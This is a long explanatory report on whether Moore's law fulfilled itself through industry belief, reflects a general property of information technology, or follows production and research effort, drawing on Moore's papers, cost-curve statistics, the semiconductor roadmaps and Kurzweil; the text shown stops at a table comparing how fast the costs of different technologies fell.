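# Is Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy or a general property of information technology? What falling cost curves show

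## What Moore's law says, and the three explanations of it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms a whole electronic circuit at once. Its components are mostly transistors, the switches that do the computing and hold the data. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology named it about a decade later. Moore's law is not a law of physics, since nothing in nature requires manufacturers to make denser chips.

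Much of the law's importance comes from falling costs. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), the lithography specialist Chris Mack puts the cost of one transistor on a chip at about $30 in the mid-1960s (in 2015 money) and at roughly a billionth of a dollar fifty years later. Some people think the cost fell so far, and at a nearly constant rate, because the industry believed in the law and kept pace with it. Others think information technologies improve this way by nature, and others think costs depend on production and research effort. This section starts with Moore's own papers because later versions of the law often leave out his reasoning.

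### Moore's argument of 1965

In the early 1960s, most engineers still wired separate transistors together by hand to build circuits. Integrated circuits cost far more, and NASA and the US military were almost the only buyers. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that integrated circuits would become cheaper than hand-wired ones and replace them.

A manufacturer processes a whole wafer (a disc of silicon), cuts it into chips and packages each one. For simple circuits, the silicon and the package cost about the same whether the chip carries five components or ten, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost per component.

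Defects work against this, because a chip with more components is more likely to have a flaw that ruins it, and the working chips have to cover the cost of the failed ones. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and package. If 90% of chips with 10 components work, each component on a working chip costs $1.11. If 60% of chips with 50 components work, the cost falls to 33 cents. If only 10% of chips with 200 components work, it rises to 50 cents. Cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the number of components increases, and the lowest point is the cheapest density to build at.

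Integration proved workable, although sceptics thought defects would rule it out. According to IEEE Spectrum, only 10 to 20% of individual transistors worked at the time, and if failures had been independent, a chip with eight of them would almost never have worked. But failures clustered, because a defect occupies a particular spot on the wafer and can disable two neighbouring transistors together. An eight-transistor chip therefore worked about as often as a single transistor.

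Moore based his forecast on how the bottom of the U had moved. He put it at 50 components per chip in 1965 and estimated that this number had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. (Ten doublings from 64, about the number on the chip that Fairchild was then preparing, give 65,536.) He had little data, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry records that he first drew the line in an internal Fairchild paper, through five points from 1959 to 1964.

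Moore checked that the forecast was physically possible. With the precision manufacturers already had, a quarter of a million components would fit into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also saw no fundamental barrier to making every chip work, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed." Packaging cost so much more than the silicon inside, he explained, that better yields (the share of chips that work) would have saved firms little. He expected them to make the effort once it paid. The founding paper therefore already contains an economic mechanism and sets no target for anyone to meet.

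Moore's forecast held up well. He had projected a roughly thousandfold rise in the number of components on a chip, and by 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, half his figure.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth in components per chip by cause to see how much of it could last. Annual doubling since the first planar transistor (a flat design that made it practical to wire transistors together on the chip) in 1959 implied an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20. Finer lines accounted for a factor of about 32, as line widths shrank from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Together these make a factor of 640, and Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness. Designers had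 learned to waste less of the surface on the gaps and wiring between components, and to make the components as small as the process allowed.

Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep thinning at the old rate, but he thought cleverness could add at most one more factor of four. Intel was working on charge-coupled devices, a kind of memory whose cells are packed together with no electrical contacts inside the array, which leaves hardly any space to save. Without further gains from cleverness, he wrote, growth might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures roughly support this, since the 640-fold increase from larger chips and thinner lines over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

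Intel dropped charge-coupled memories because they were too error-prone. According to IEEE Spectrum, the number of components on processors still doubled about every two years, as it had since the early 1970s. Memory chips, which are simpler to design, doubled in about eighteen months. Moore's rate was about right for processors even though the product he had based his argument on failed, so a good forecast is weak evidence for the explanation that came with it.

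### Components, cost and speed

At least three quantities are called Moore's law. The first is the number of components per chip, which both of Moore's papers plot. In 1965 he meant the number at which each component is cheapest, not the largest number anyone could build. The second is the cost of a transistor. The third is computing speed, which is what the popular figure of a doubling every eighteen months describes. David House, an Intel executive, derived that figure in 1975 by combining the increase in the number of transistors with the increase in their speed.

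Density, cost per transistor and speed need not move together. Cost per transistor is the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon multiplied by the area of one transistor, so denser chips mean cheaper transistors only if the cost per square centimetre doesn't rise as fast as density. For decades it didn't, and IEEE Spectrum describes why: yields rose from around 20% in the 1970s to 80 or 90%, wafers grew, and lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern) became a hundred times as expensive but also a hundred times as fast. Speed depended on a separate scaling rule, under which smaller transistors switched faster without using more power per unit of area.

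From here on, this report follows the cost per transistor because, unlike a count of components, it can be compared with figures for other technologies, such as the cost of a gigabyte of storage or of reading a genome. A cost curve plots a unit cost like these against time. In its generalized sense, Moore's law describes any cost that falls exponentially with time, at whatever rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) apply this version to dozens of technologies.

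### How to read a cost curve

An exponential fall is hard to read on ordinary axes because the line drops steeply and then runs so close to the bottom of the chart that a further halving is invisible. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from $100 to $10 is as tall as the step from 10 cents to 1 cent. A cost that falls by the same percentage every year then makes a straight line. But a logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small. Chips in 1975 had half the components Moore had predicted, yet the gap on his chart was modest because it was only one doubling out of ten.

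The slope of the line is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond write the idealized curve as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the drift, negative when cost is falling. For transistors, with 38 years of data, they estimate a drift of −0.50. That does not mean a fall of 50% a year. The cost after one year is e^(−0.50), or about 0.61, of what it was, which is a fall of 39%. The halving time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the size of the drift: 0.693 / 0.50, or about 1.4 years. After ten years the cost is about 1/150 of the starting figure. Solar panels, with a drift of −0.10, get about 10% cheaper a year and take seven years to halve.

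Converted the same way, Moore's figure of a tenfold fall in cost between 1965 and 1970 is a drift of −0.46, and Mack's fall from $30 to a billionth of a dollar over fifty years is a drift of −0.48. Both are surprisingly close to −0.50, given how rough the endpoints are. If a chip always cost the same to make, the familiar doubling of components every two years would give a slower drift of −0.35, or a 29% fall in cost per component each year. Component count and cost are separate series, so a claim about one does not automatically apply to the other.

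Costs don't fall smoothly, so the drift is paired with a volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. Even for transistors, the textbook case of steady progress, Farmer and Lafond find a volatility of 0.24. If these changes follow a bell curve, the cost of transistors fell by between 23% and 52% in about two years out of three.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

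The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Merton defines such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false belief true. He contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is the same whatever astronomers predict. He adds that the prophet will afterwards point to events as proof of having been right. Moore's law raises the same difficulty, because we would expect fifty years of successful forecasts whether the belief caused the progress or only described it.

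The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) proposes a sharper test in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A belief caused an outcome if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs also requires that the people involved not realize this and think their belief simply describes the facts. He therefore excludes conventions such as driving on the left, which British drivers know depends only on everyone expecting it. Chip makers are probably closer to the drivers than to the depositors, since many of them knew that their own work kept the curve going. The broader definition is enough here: a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it.

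Confidence also can't shrink a transistor unless the physics and the funding allow it, whereas withdrawals alone can break a bank. The plausible claim is therefore that belief in Moore's law determined which of the feasible rates of progress the industry followed. It would have done this mainly through the roadmap, a published industry schedule of technical targets and their dates. If so, changing the targets should change the rate of progress. With the market and the science otherwise unchanged, a schedule that calls for a new generation of chips every two years should produce faster progress than one that calls for it every three.

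The second explanation is that the pace of Moore's law is a property of information technology in general. Farmer and Lafond report that costs also fall exponentially for many products unrelated to computing, though mostly far more slowly, so this explanation has to account for the speed of the decline, not just its exponential form. If handling information makes a technology improve fast, then information technologies built on unrelated physics should also fall quickly in cost, even without a shared target. Hard disks are an imperfect test of this. They store data magnetically and gain nothing directly from denser transistors, but as Farmer and Lafond point out, computers need storage, so the two technologies are closely tied. A convincing comparison would need a technology whose market and planning, as well as its physics, are independent of chips.

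The third explanation is that costs fall because of effort, not the passage of time itself. Its best-known form is Wright's law, also called the experience curve, which says that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (the total number of units ever made). Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer trace it to Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane at a given plant falls in this way. If the fall is 20% per doubling and the thousandth aeroplane costs $100,000, the two-thousandth costs $80,000 and the four-thousandth $64,000, however many years the plant takes to build them. Other versions use research spending instead of cumulative production, or use both.

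If effort drives cost, the yearly rate of decline should rise and fall with production and research. But when cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, as it does for many products, Wright's law also predicts that cost will fall by a steady percentage, just as Moore's law does. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that the two laws can then hardly be told apart from cost data. They predict different costs only when production changes abruptly or stalls. If production stalls, Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that the decline will nearly stop.

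A fall in cost can also raise production, because cheaper goods sell better, and the data then look as though production had lowered the cost. Belief is hard to separate from effort, since it can affect chips only by getting firms to spend on research and factories. If effort and cost moved together, either explanation could therefore be right, and telling them apart depends on what changed first. A change of target while the market stayed the same would test belief. To test effort, we could look at whether costs began to fall at a different rate after something outside the industry, such as a wartime order, caused a jump in production or research.

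## The case that belief set the pace

Many of the people who built the chip industry think belief in Moore's law helped make it true. Moore himself avoided the term "Moore's law" for decades. According to *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023), he relaxed about it once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress." He also agreed that the law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Carver Mead said the law was really about people's belief in the future and their willingness to put energy into bringing it about.

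The Dutch supplier ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, describes the law in much the same way. Its *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022) calls the law a highly ambitious target that the industry set itself, more for economic than physical reasons.

These people watched firms set their schedules, so their testimony is some evidence that belief set the pace. But they were looking back on a success, and crediting it to the industry's shared conviction gives them part of the credit. Mead's own role suggests that conviction was not enough by itself. He took Moore's latest plots to universities, electronics companies and the military. Most people assumed that transistors would work worse as they shrank, but Mead showed that they would work better. His listeners therefore had a physical reason, as well as Moore's plots, to think the pace was possible.

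### Forecasts as targets

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie worked this view out in most detail. He was arguing against economists who wrote of a technology's "natural trajectory", a direction of improvement that research follows once it has started that way. The phrase suggests that improvement needs only an initial push and then continues by itself. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie replies that people have to keep supplying the momentum behind a pattern of technical change. Such patterns last, he writes, "in part because technologists and others believe they will be persistent."

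His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field broadly agreed that top speeds would rise about tenfold every five years, which is a doubling every eighteen months. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had decided it must run ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. An expert he asked said the basic chips would be about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

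The forecast also limited what designers attempted. A machine much faster than the trend would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Managers and financiers would have considered those risks even if a designer ignored them. People used the expected rate to judge which ambitions were realistic, so a shared forecast can keep an industry below the fastest pace it could manage.

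MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the Japanese designers, so much of this rests on one man's account. The ETA10 calculation also took the fourfold improvement in chips as given. The forecast determined how many processors went into the machine but did not affect how fast chips improved. We can conclude that engineers in a neighbouring industry planned around a forecast, which makes it plausible that chipmakers did too.

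A prophecy can fulfil itself even when people dislike what it predicts. MacKenzie points out that some managers mechanized their factories reluctantly because they assumed that rival firms and other countries would mechanize too. Some people feared that more accurate missiles would tempt a government to strike first, but didn't oppose the improvement because they thought it was inevitable. He also accepts that belief has limits, since many widely held predictions about technology turn out false and the material world restricts which patterns can last.

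### Why chip firms have to keep in step

A chipmaker can't easily speed up alone. To print thinner lines, it needs a new lithography machine, a light-sensitive coating that suits the machine, and an etching process that can follow the finer pattern. Different companies develop these, and each has to start years before the first chip goes on sale. If the coating comes two years late, the chipmaker's expensive new machine sits idle.

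The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, adds that the industry's way of doing research made planning harder. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range work to companies such as IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers copied them, that work moved to equipment suppliers, universities, consortia and governments, none of which knew everything the others were doing. A shared target let them all aim at the same date without knowing each other's plans. Mody cites the historian David Brock, who compares Moore's law to an act of Congress because the leading institutions in effect agreed to maintain it. Mody writes that even chief executives are largely locked in because they believe their collaborators and competitors are.

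A small game shows how this could work. Suppose a chipmaker and an equipment supplier each choose a fast or a slow schedule without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives the chipmaker's profit first and the supplier's second, in arbitrary units.

| | Supplier fast | Supplier slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker fast** | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| **Chipmaker slow** | 1, −1 | 2, 2 |

If the supplier is fast, the chipmaker earns 3 by being fast and 1 by being slow. If the supplier is slow, the chipmaker loses 1 by being fast and earns 2 by being slow. The supplier faces the same payoffs. The game therefore has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), one in which both firms are fast and one in which both are slow, because in either case neither firm gains by changing its schedule alone. Both firms prefer the fast outcome, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it.

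Each firm's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to be fast. Let p be the chipmaker's estimate of the probability that the supplier will be fast. A fast schedule then earns 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, on average, while a slow one earns p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. Fast is better only when p is above 0.6. A chipmaker that thinks the odds are even will choose slow, and so will a supplier that thinks the same of the chipmaker, though both would earn more by going fast together. A forecast that both trust can raise each firm's estimate above 0.6 even if costs and physical limits stay the same.

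The need for a common forecast grows with the number of firms. Suppose the chipmaker depends on ten independent suppliers, and a delay by any one of them leaves it with the mismatch payoff. Even if each supplier is 95% likely to be on time, the chance that all ten are on time is 59.9%, just short of what the fast schedule requires.

But a forecast can't sustain a pace that the technology doesn't allow. If the fast process fails however well the firms coordinate, each firm might get −1 instead of 3 when both choose fast. Slow is then the better choice whatever the other firm does, so the only stable outcome is both choosing slow.

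In a less obvious case in between, the fast pace still works but has become so expensive that it earns each firm only 1.5. Both firms would earn 2 if they slowed down together, but a firm that slows down alone earns 1, so neither wants to move first. Belief could therefore keep an industry at a pace that its members would rather abandon together, which is close to what Mody means by "locked in".

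The game fits a chipmaker and its supplier better than it fits two rivals. If a firm can take its competitor's customers by releasing a better chip sooner, it has a reason to hurry, no matter what schedule the competitor follows. Rivals could then keep up a fast pace without a shared forecast.

### The 64K memory chip

The memory business around 1980 shows how a chipmaker could suffer by falling behind its rivals. The main product was the DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, which holds the data a computer is working on. Manufacturers usually released a new generation every two to three years, and each stored four times as much as the last. Buyers could easily replace one firm's chips with another's, so price and quality decided most sales. A manufacturer's cost per chip fell quickly as its output grew. The first firm to market could build up volume while prices were still high, but a latecomer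 had to match falling prices while its own costs were higher.

In 1976, US companies introduced the 16K generation, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five electronics companies together in a joint research programme. The programme ran until 1979, and the government paid about 40% of the cost. The next generation was the 64K chip, which stores 65,536 bits. Most US manufacturers built new design and production techniques into it to get ahead on the 256K chip that would follow, but they ran into unexpected problems and fell behind. The Japanese firms improved their 16K designs instead. They reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals and went on to dominate the generation. Of the US firms, only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by quickly redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

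The American firms lost because they attempted too much, which supports the idea that, at the industry's pace, firms could lose by being too ambitious as well as by being late. Belief in Moore's law is harder to identify as the cause of that pace. Before the Japanese entered, only a few US firms could make a new generation of memory, and if they all ran into problems, it came out late. After the Japanese entered, a delay in one country gave firms in another a chance to take the market, and firms using different methods were less likely to fail at the same time.

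Competition changed while the forecast stayed the same, and the 64K chip came out roughly when people had expected it, although most US firms weren't ready. Belief in Moore's law may still have helped firms guess when their rivals would ship, since the past trend was the obvious guide. But the threat of losing the market could have kept them on schedule even if none of them had heard of Moore's law.

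### Intel's use of the law

The historian Christophe Lécuyer instead argues, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), that Moore designed the law as a management tool to push forward new processes and products at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat other firms. Intel could keep to the curve only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They later set up the national and international roadmaps to control the direction and timing of innovation. Lécuyer thinks this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

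Here a firm persuades others to match its own plan, whereas in Merton's bank run nobody intends the bank to fail. The firm can also back its forecast with orders. A supplier who doubts Moore's law may still build a faster machine if Intel is likely to buy it, so in the game Intel's purchasing plans alone could raise p.

We can also use the dates in the roadmaps to test the two accounts. If a shared public forecast set the pace, the forecast should have changed before the pace did. If Intel set it, the pace should have followed Intel's plans even when they differed from the published schedule.

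### The roadmaps and the two-year cycle

In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, held the workshop that led to the first roadmap. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, describes how firms in such a process agree on common performance targets, identify the technologies and milestones that might get them there, and settle on a common path for research. The association published new editions in 1994 and 1997, and at the end of the decade industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined an international version. The international roadmap looked about fifteen years ahead and rated how ready each possible technology was, but it left firms to plan their own research and did not model the market.

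It was never quite clear whether the roadmap's dates were targets or predictions. Garcia calls them targets, while the international roadmap's own guidance describes them as best current estimates and counts a technology as in production once a second company has started making it within three months of the first. Spencer and Seidel (2004), writing from International SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, open *International Technology Roadmaps* with a proverb about the difficulty of predicting the future. The ambiguity fits the self-fulfilling explanation, since a prediction can act as a target only if people treat it as one.

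In the early 1990s a new manufacturing generation arrived about every three years. IEEE Spectrum dates the 4-megabit memory generation to 1989 and the 16-megabit one to 1992. By the end of the decade, leading firms were introducing a new generation every two years. Each generation made lines about 30% thinner and so halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of a square centimetre of silicon stayed the same, the cost per transistor would fall 21% a year on a three-year cycle (a drift of −0.23) and 29% a year on a two-year cycle (a drift of −0.35).

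Cost data alone would reveal such a shift very slowly, so the dates of the generations are more useful here. Farmer and Lafond found a volatility of 0.24 for transistors, so the average yearly change over n years has a standard error of about 0.24/√n. A shift of 0.12 would take some 16 or 17 years to differ from the old drift by two standard errors, even if we knew the old drift exactly.

The 1994 roadmap kept to the three-year cycle, scheduling chips with 0.35-micrometre lines for 1995, 0.25-micrometre lines for 1998 and 0.18-micrometre lines for 2001. Leading manufacturers had 0.25-micrometre chips in production in 1997, a year early, and the 1997 edition changed its date to match. It also moved the 0.18-micrometre generation forward to 1999, and manufacturers met that date. But the 1999 edition returned to a three-year gap and scheduled the next generation, with 0.13-micrometre lines,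 for 2002. Manufacturers had it in production in 2001, and that year's edition changed the date again.

The industry therefore moved to a two-year cycle before its published schedule did, and the schedule continued to project a return to the slower cycle. This counts against the simplest version of the belief theory, in which firms sped up to follow the roadmap. The roadmap's 1997 edition may have helped keep the next step on time, but the faster cycle had already begun by then.

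There are two ways to defend a role for belief. Firms may have treated a published date as one to beat. If every firm knew that its rivals were aiming for 1998, the obvious way to get ahead was to aim for 1997, and the roadmap would then have sped the industry up without ever listing a two-year cycle. Or firms may have changed their private plans first and put the new dates in the roadmap later. That would fit Lécuyer's account, though the cause would then be decisions inside a few companies rather than a belief that everyone shared. Only those companies' planning documents could show whether the plans or the roadmap changed first.

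Others credit competition. The economist Dale Jorgenson linked the faster fall in chip prices after 1995 to a shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle, which he attributed to stiffer competition. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, identifies three major forces that transformed the industry in the 1990s. Because so much changed at once, the fact that roadmaps and a faster cycle arrived in the same decade is weak evidence that the roadmaps sped up the cycle.

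The planners also could not make a technology arrive on schedule. The industry expected to start using extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer lines with light of a much shorter wavelength, as early as 2004. IEEE Spectrum was still reporting delays in 2015, when manufacturers were printing the finest patterns in two passes with older machines. By 2022 ASML had the new machines in high-volume production. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors in the meantime, so the shared target may have kept them working towards smaller chips even though the planners had expected a different method.

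The international roadmap ended in the mid-2010s because, according to Semiconductor Digest, only a few companies were still developing the most advanced manufacturing processes, and each had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with the others. A successor continues under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, chaired by Paolo Gargini, formerly of Intel. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) includes a notice that the roadmap is for technology assessment only and disregards commercial considerations for individual products.

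In the game, a public forecast matters most when many firms have to guess what the others will do. A handful of chipmakers can talk directly to their main supplier, so the end of the roadmap doesn't mean that firms stopped coordinating. Shrinking transistors was also getting harder when the roadmap ended, so slower progress afterwards would not prove that the roadmap had sustained the earlier pace.

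### A trend older than the belief

Transistors had been getting cheaper for years before anyone could have acted on Moore's law. The line in Moore's 1965 paper starts in 1959, with Fairchild's first planar transistor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Remembering the Legacy of Trailblazing Technologist Gordon Moore*, he said in 2015 that he had thought he was "just showing a local trend" and had wanted people to see how the industry would make electronics cheap. In a 2005 interview, he said he didn't think anyone had planned their business around his 1975 forecast or even paid it much attention.

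This seems to conflict with Lécuyer's account, in which Moore used the law as a tool at both Fairchild and Intel. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers at Stanford and on interviews with people who had worked at Intel, and such papers are usually more reliable than someone's memory thirty years later. Both accounts could be right if Moore steered his own company by the curve while most of the industry ignored it. But if Moore is even roughly right about the 1970s, there was no industry-wide prophecy for about the first fifteen years of the trend. Observers did not commonly identify the industry's pace with Moore's law until the mid-1980s.

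The number of components per chip doubled about every year until the mid-1970s and about every two years afterwards. The comparison is rough, because early chips had a lot of wasted space that designers could use up only once. But it gives little support to the idea that belief sped up progress.

Belief could instead have kept the pace steady. If so, we should see fewer delays and smaller yearly swings after the early 1980s, and there is some sign of this. Earlier versions of the law had held for only a few years at a time. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months, and an exponential curve at that rate accounts for 76% of the variation among 43 chips. But manufacturing also became more uniform in those years. Firms had earlier used at least eleven families of circuit design, and by then almost all important products used just one. Two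 products, memory chips and microprocessors, drove most of the advances in production. Fewer designs and steadier methods would have made progress more regular even if nobody had believed in the law.

Some of the regularity also comes from how people chose the data and changed the definition. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to the possible limit. Leaving them out made sense for his purpose, since he was plotting the most components that manufacturers could economically put on a chip, and designers at the time weren't using all of that capacity. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the chart in two popular articles in 1977. Moore had labelled it as showing "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's label left out "complex". Readers saw what looked like almost twenty years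 of unbroken growth in the complexity of chips generally, though the missing chips would have fallen below the line.

People then applied the law to whichever products fitted it. By the early 1980s many took it to be about the density of memory chips, because microprocessors had fewer transistors and would have fallen below the curve. When microprocessors became more important, people began to count their transistors separately or measure their speed. The rate changed as well. Moore forecast in 1975 that doubling would slow towards the end of the decade, but it slowed almost at once, so chips had fewer components than he had expected. The 26-month doubling time for memory came from later measurements, and people called that Moore's law too.

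Moore also had inside knowledge. Fairchild had not yet released the last chip on his 1965 chart, and he based his 1975 forecast partly on memory chips that he knew were in development. These predictions would have impressed people outside the industry more than those who had seen the same plans.

The law could still have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. Firms could act on its reputation for accuracy whether or not it deserved that reputation, and Merton had in mind beliefs that start out partly false. Noyce's simplified chart may have been more persuasive than an accurate one. But the law's success can't serve as evidence that belief caused the progress, because some of that success came from redefining the law. Firms also can't have aimed at a doubling time that someone worked out afterwards. To show that they followed the law, we would need targets that they wrote down in advance. The 1990s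 roadmaps are the best public example, but they cover only one clear change of pace, and manufacturers made that change before the roadmaps did.

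## The case that rapid cost decline is a property of information technology

People were making calculating machines faster and cheaper long before Moore published his forecast in 1965. *transcending moores law* (steve.blog, 2009) discusses a chart of the best computers of each period and notes that their builders "did not realize that they were on a predictive curve." Moore's forecast can't have influenced engineers who had never heard of it, so perhaps costs fell because these machines process information.

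The strong version of this idea is that every information technology improves exponentially or faster, and that whenever one device reaches its limits, another takes over and continues the trend. The modest version is only that information technologies tend to improve faster than other technologies, because people can store, move and process information in ever smaller things, and that this improvement may slow down or stop.

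### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the strong version its best-known form in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Under his law of accelerating returns, the rate of change in evolving systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. Any single device follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. As the device nears its limit, inventors turn to a replacement. Computing went from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then chips, and Kurzweil expects further replacements.

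*What Next?*, a late-1990s list of research goals for computing, similarly describes an information industry that kept doubling for a century by inventing ways around each barrier. But it warns that exponential growth can't go on forever. It also limits this claim of doubling to the underlying hardware, since the field's scientific literature grew by only about 15% a year.

Kurzweil's reason for expecting the trend to last is a feedback loop: engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. If computing in turn adds to knowledge at a proportional rate, then

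dW/dt = kW

and W grows as e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, as e^(ct). The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W, and now the logarithm of W grows exponentially too, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The acceleration therefore comes from rising expenditure. Even the strong version borrows something from the view that effort drives progress.

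Kurzweil has also written that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber give examples that contradict this claim, taken literally. Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for about two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The yearly increase in the natural logarithm of capacity fell from 0.46 to 0.35 and then to 0.17. Kurzweil knew about the clock speeds, but he usually relies on price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that this was still growing exponentially when they checked.

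Part of the disagreement is over the word "exponential". When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the claimed trends, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which ran 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars, with one that ran a billion and cost $2,000. But Tuomi was asking whether the rate of improvement had been constant, not whether the improvement was large. Two data points can't answer that, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two positive values.

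The strong version is also hard to refute. If a device stops improving, defenders of the strong version can say that the device has reached the top of its S-curve and that a successor is on the way. To make this testable, they would have to say how soon the successor must arrive.

### The long series

The most useful long-run data group technologies by what they do, so that a series can continue when one device replaces another. In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee collected data on how much information people could store in a given volume, how fast they could send it and how fast they could calculate. They also tracked each measure per dollar, giving six series. The storage data run from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks, the transmission data from single cables to optical fibre, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to modern chips. They kept only the data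 points that set a new record, fitted straight lines to the logarithms and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the same data more carefully. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The straight-line fits assumed that the trend had no bend and that errors in different years were unrelated, and neither assumption held. Using a more flexible curve, the paper rejected a constant rate of growth in all six cases and found that doubling times had become shorter.

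One curve that fits this pattern is a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 years, at which point performance would become infinite. Nagy and colleagues call this a mathematical singularity and point out that it is physically impossible, so if the hyperbola is right, the trend has to change before then. They couldn't date the singularities with any useful precision. They also couldn't distinguish the hyperbola from Kurzweil's double exponential, or from two exponential pieces joined at a breakpoint, because the curves nearly coincide over the period with data, even though they diverge widely afterwards.

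In his 2007 work on the long history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus used his own measures of processing speed and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. This conflicts with steve.blog's claim that the world wars and the Great Depression made no meaningful difference to the long-term path. Nagy and his co-authors find that a break fits the data well, but they don't interpret the dates of their fitted breaks as marking technological revolutions.

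A changing rate is a problem for the view that information technology improves quickly by nature. Punch cards and mechanical calculators also handled information, but their performance doubled much more slowly than that of chips. If something about information makes progress fast, it had little effect until the right device existed. Electronic switches began to replace gears and relays around the time of Nordhaus's break, which could explain the faster progress. But the war also brought governments into computing as customers with large budgets and urgent needs, so greater effort could explain the break equally well.

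Koh and Magee's method also produces some of the continuity that Kurzweil's argument needs. A series of records can't go down. When one device stops improving, the series stays flat until another beats it, and a device that never sets a record never appears. This makes the transition from one technology to the next look smoother than it was for the people involved, though it doesn't guarantee exponential growth.

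### Information technologies compared with others

Testing the modest version requires a comparison with technologies that don't handle information. Farmer and Lafond provide one by estimating the drifts of 53 technologies whose costs fell significantly. The table gives the five most closely connected with information, followed by four of the other 48. Laser diodes are semiconductor lasers that send signals down optical fibres and read optical discs.

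| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Yearly fall in cost | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 57% | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 44% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 39% | 1.4 |
| DRAM memory | 37 | −0.45 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 30% | 1.9 |
| Polyester fibre (fastest of the other 48) | 13 | −0.12 | 11% | 5.8 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 10% | 6.9 |
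| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | −0.07 | 7% | 9.9 |
| Carbon black (slowest of the other 48) | 9 | −0.01 | 1% | 69 |

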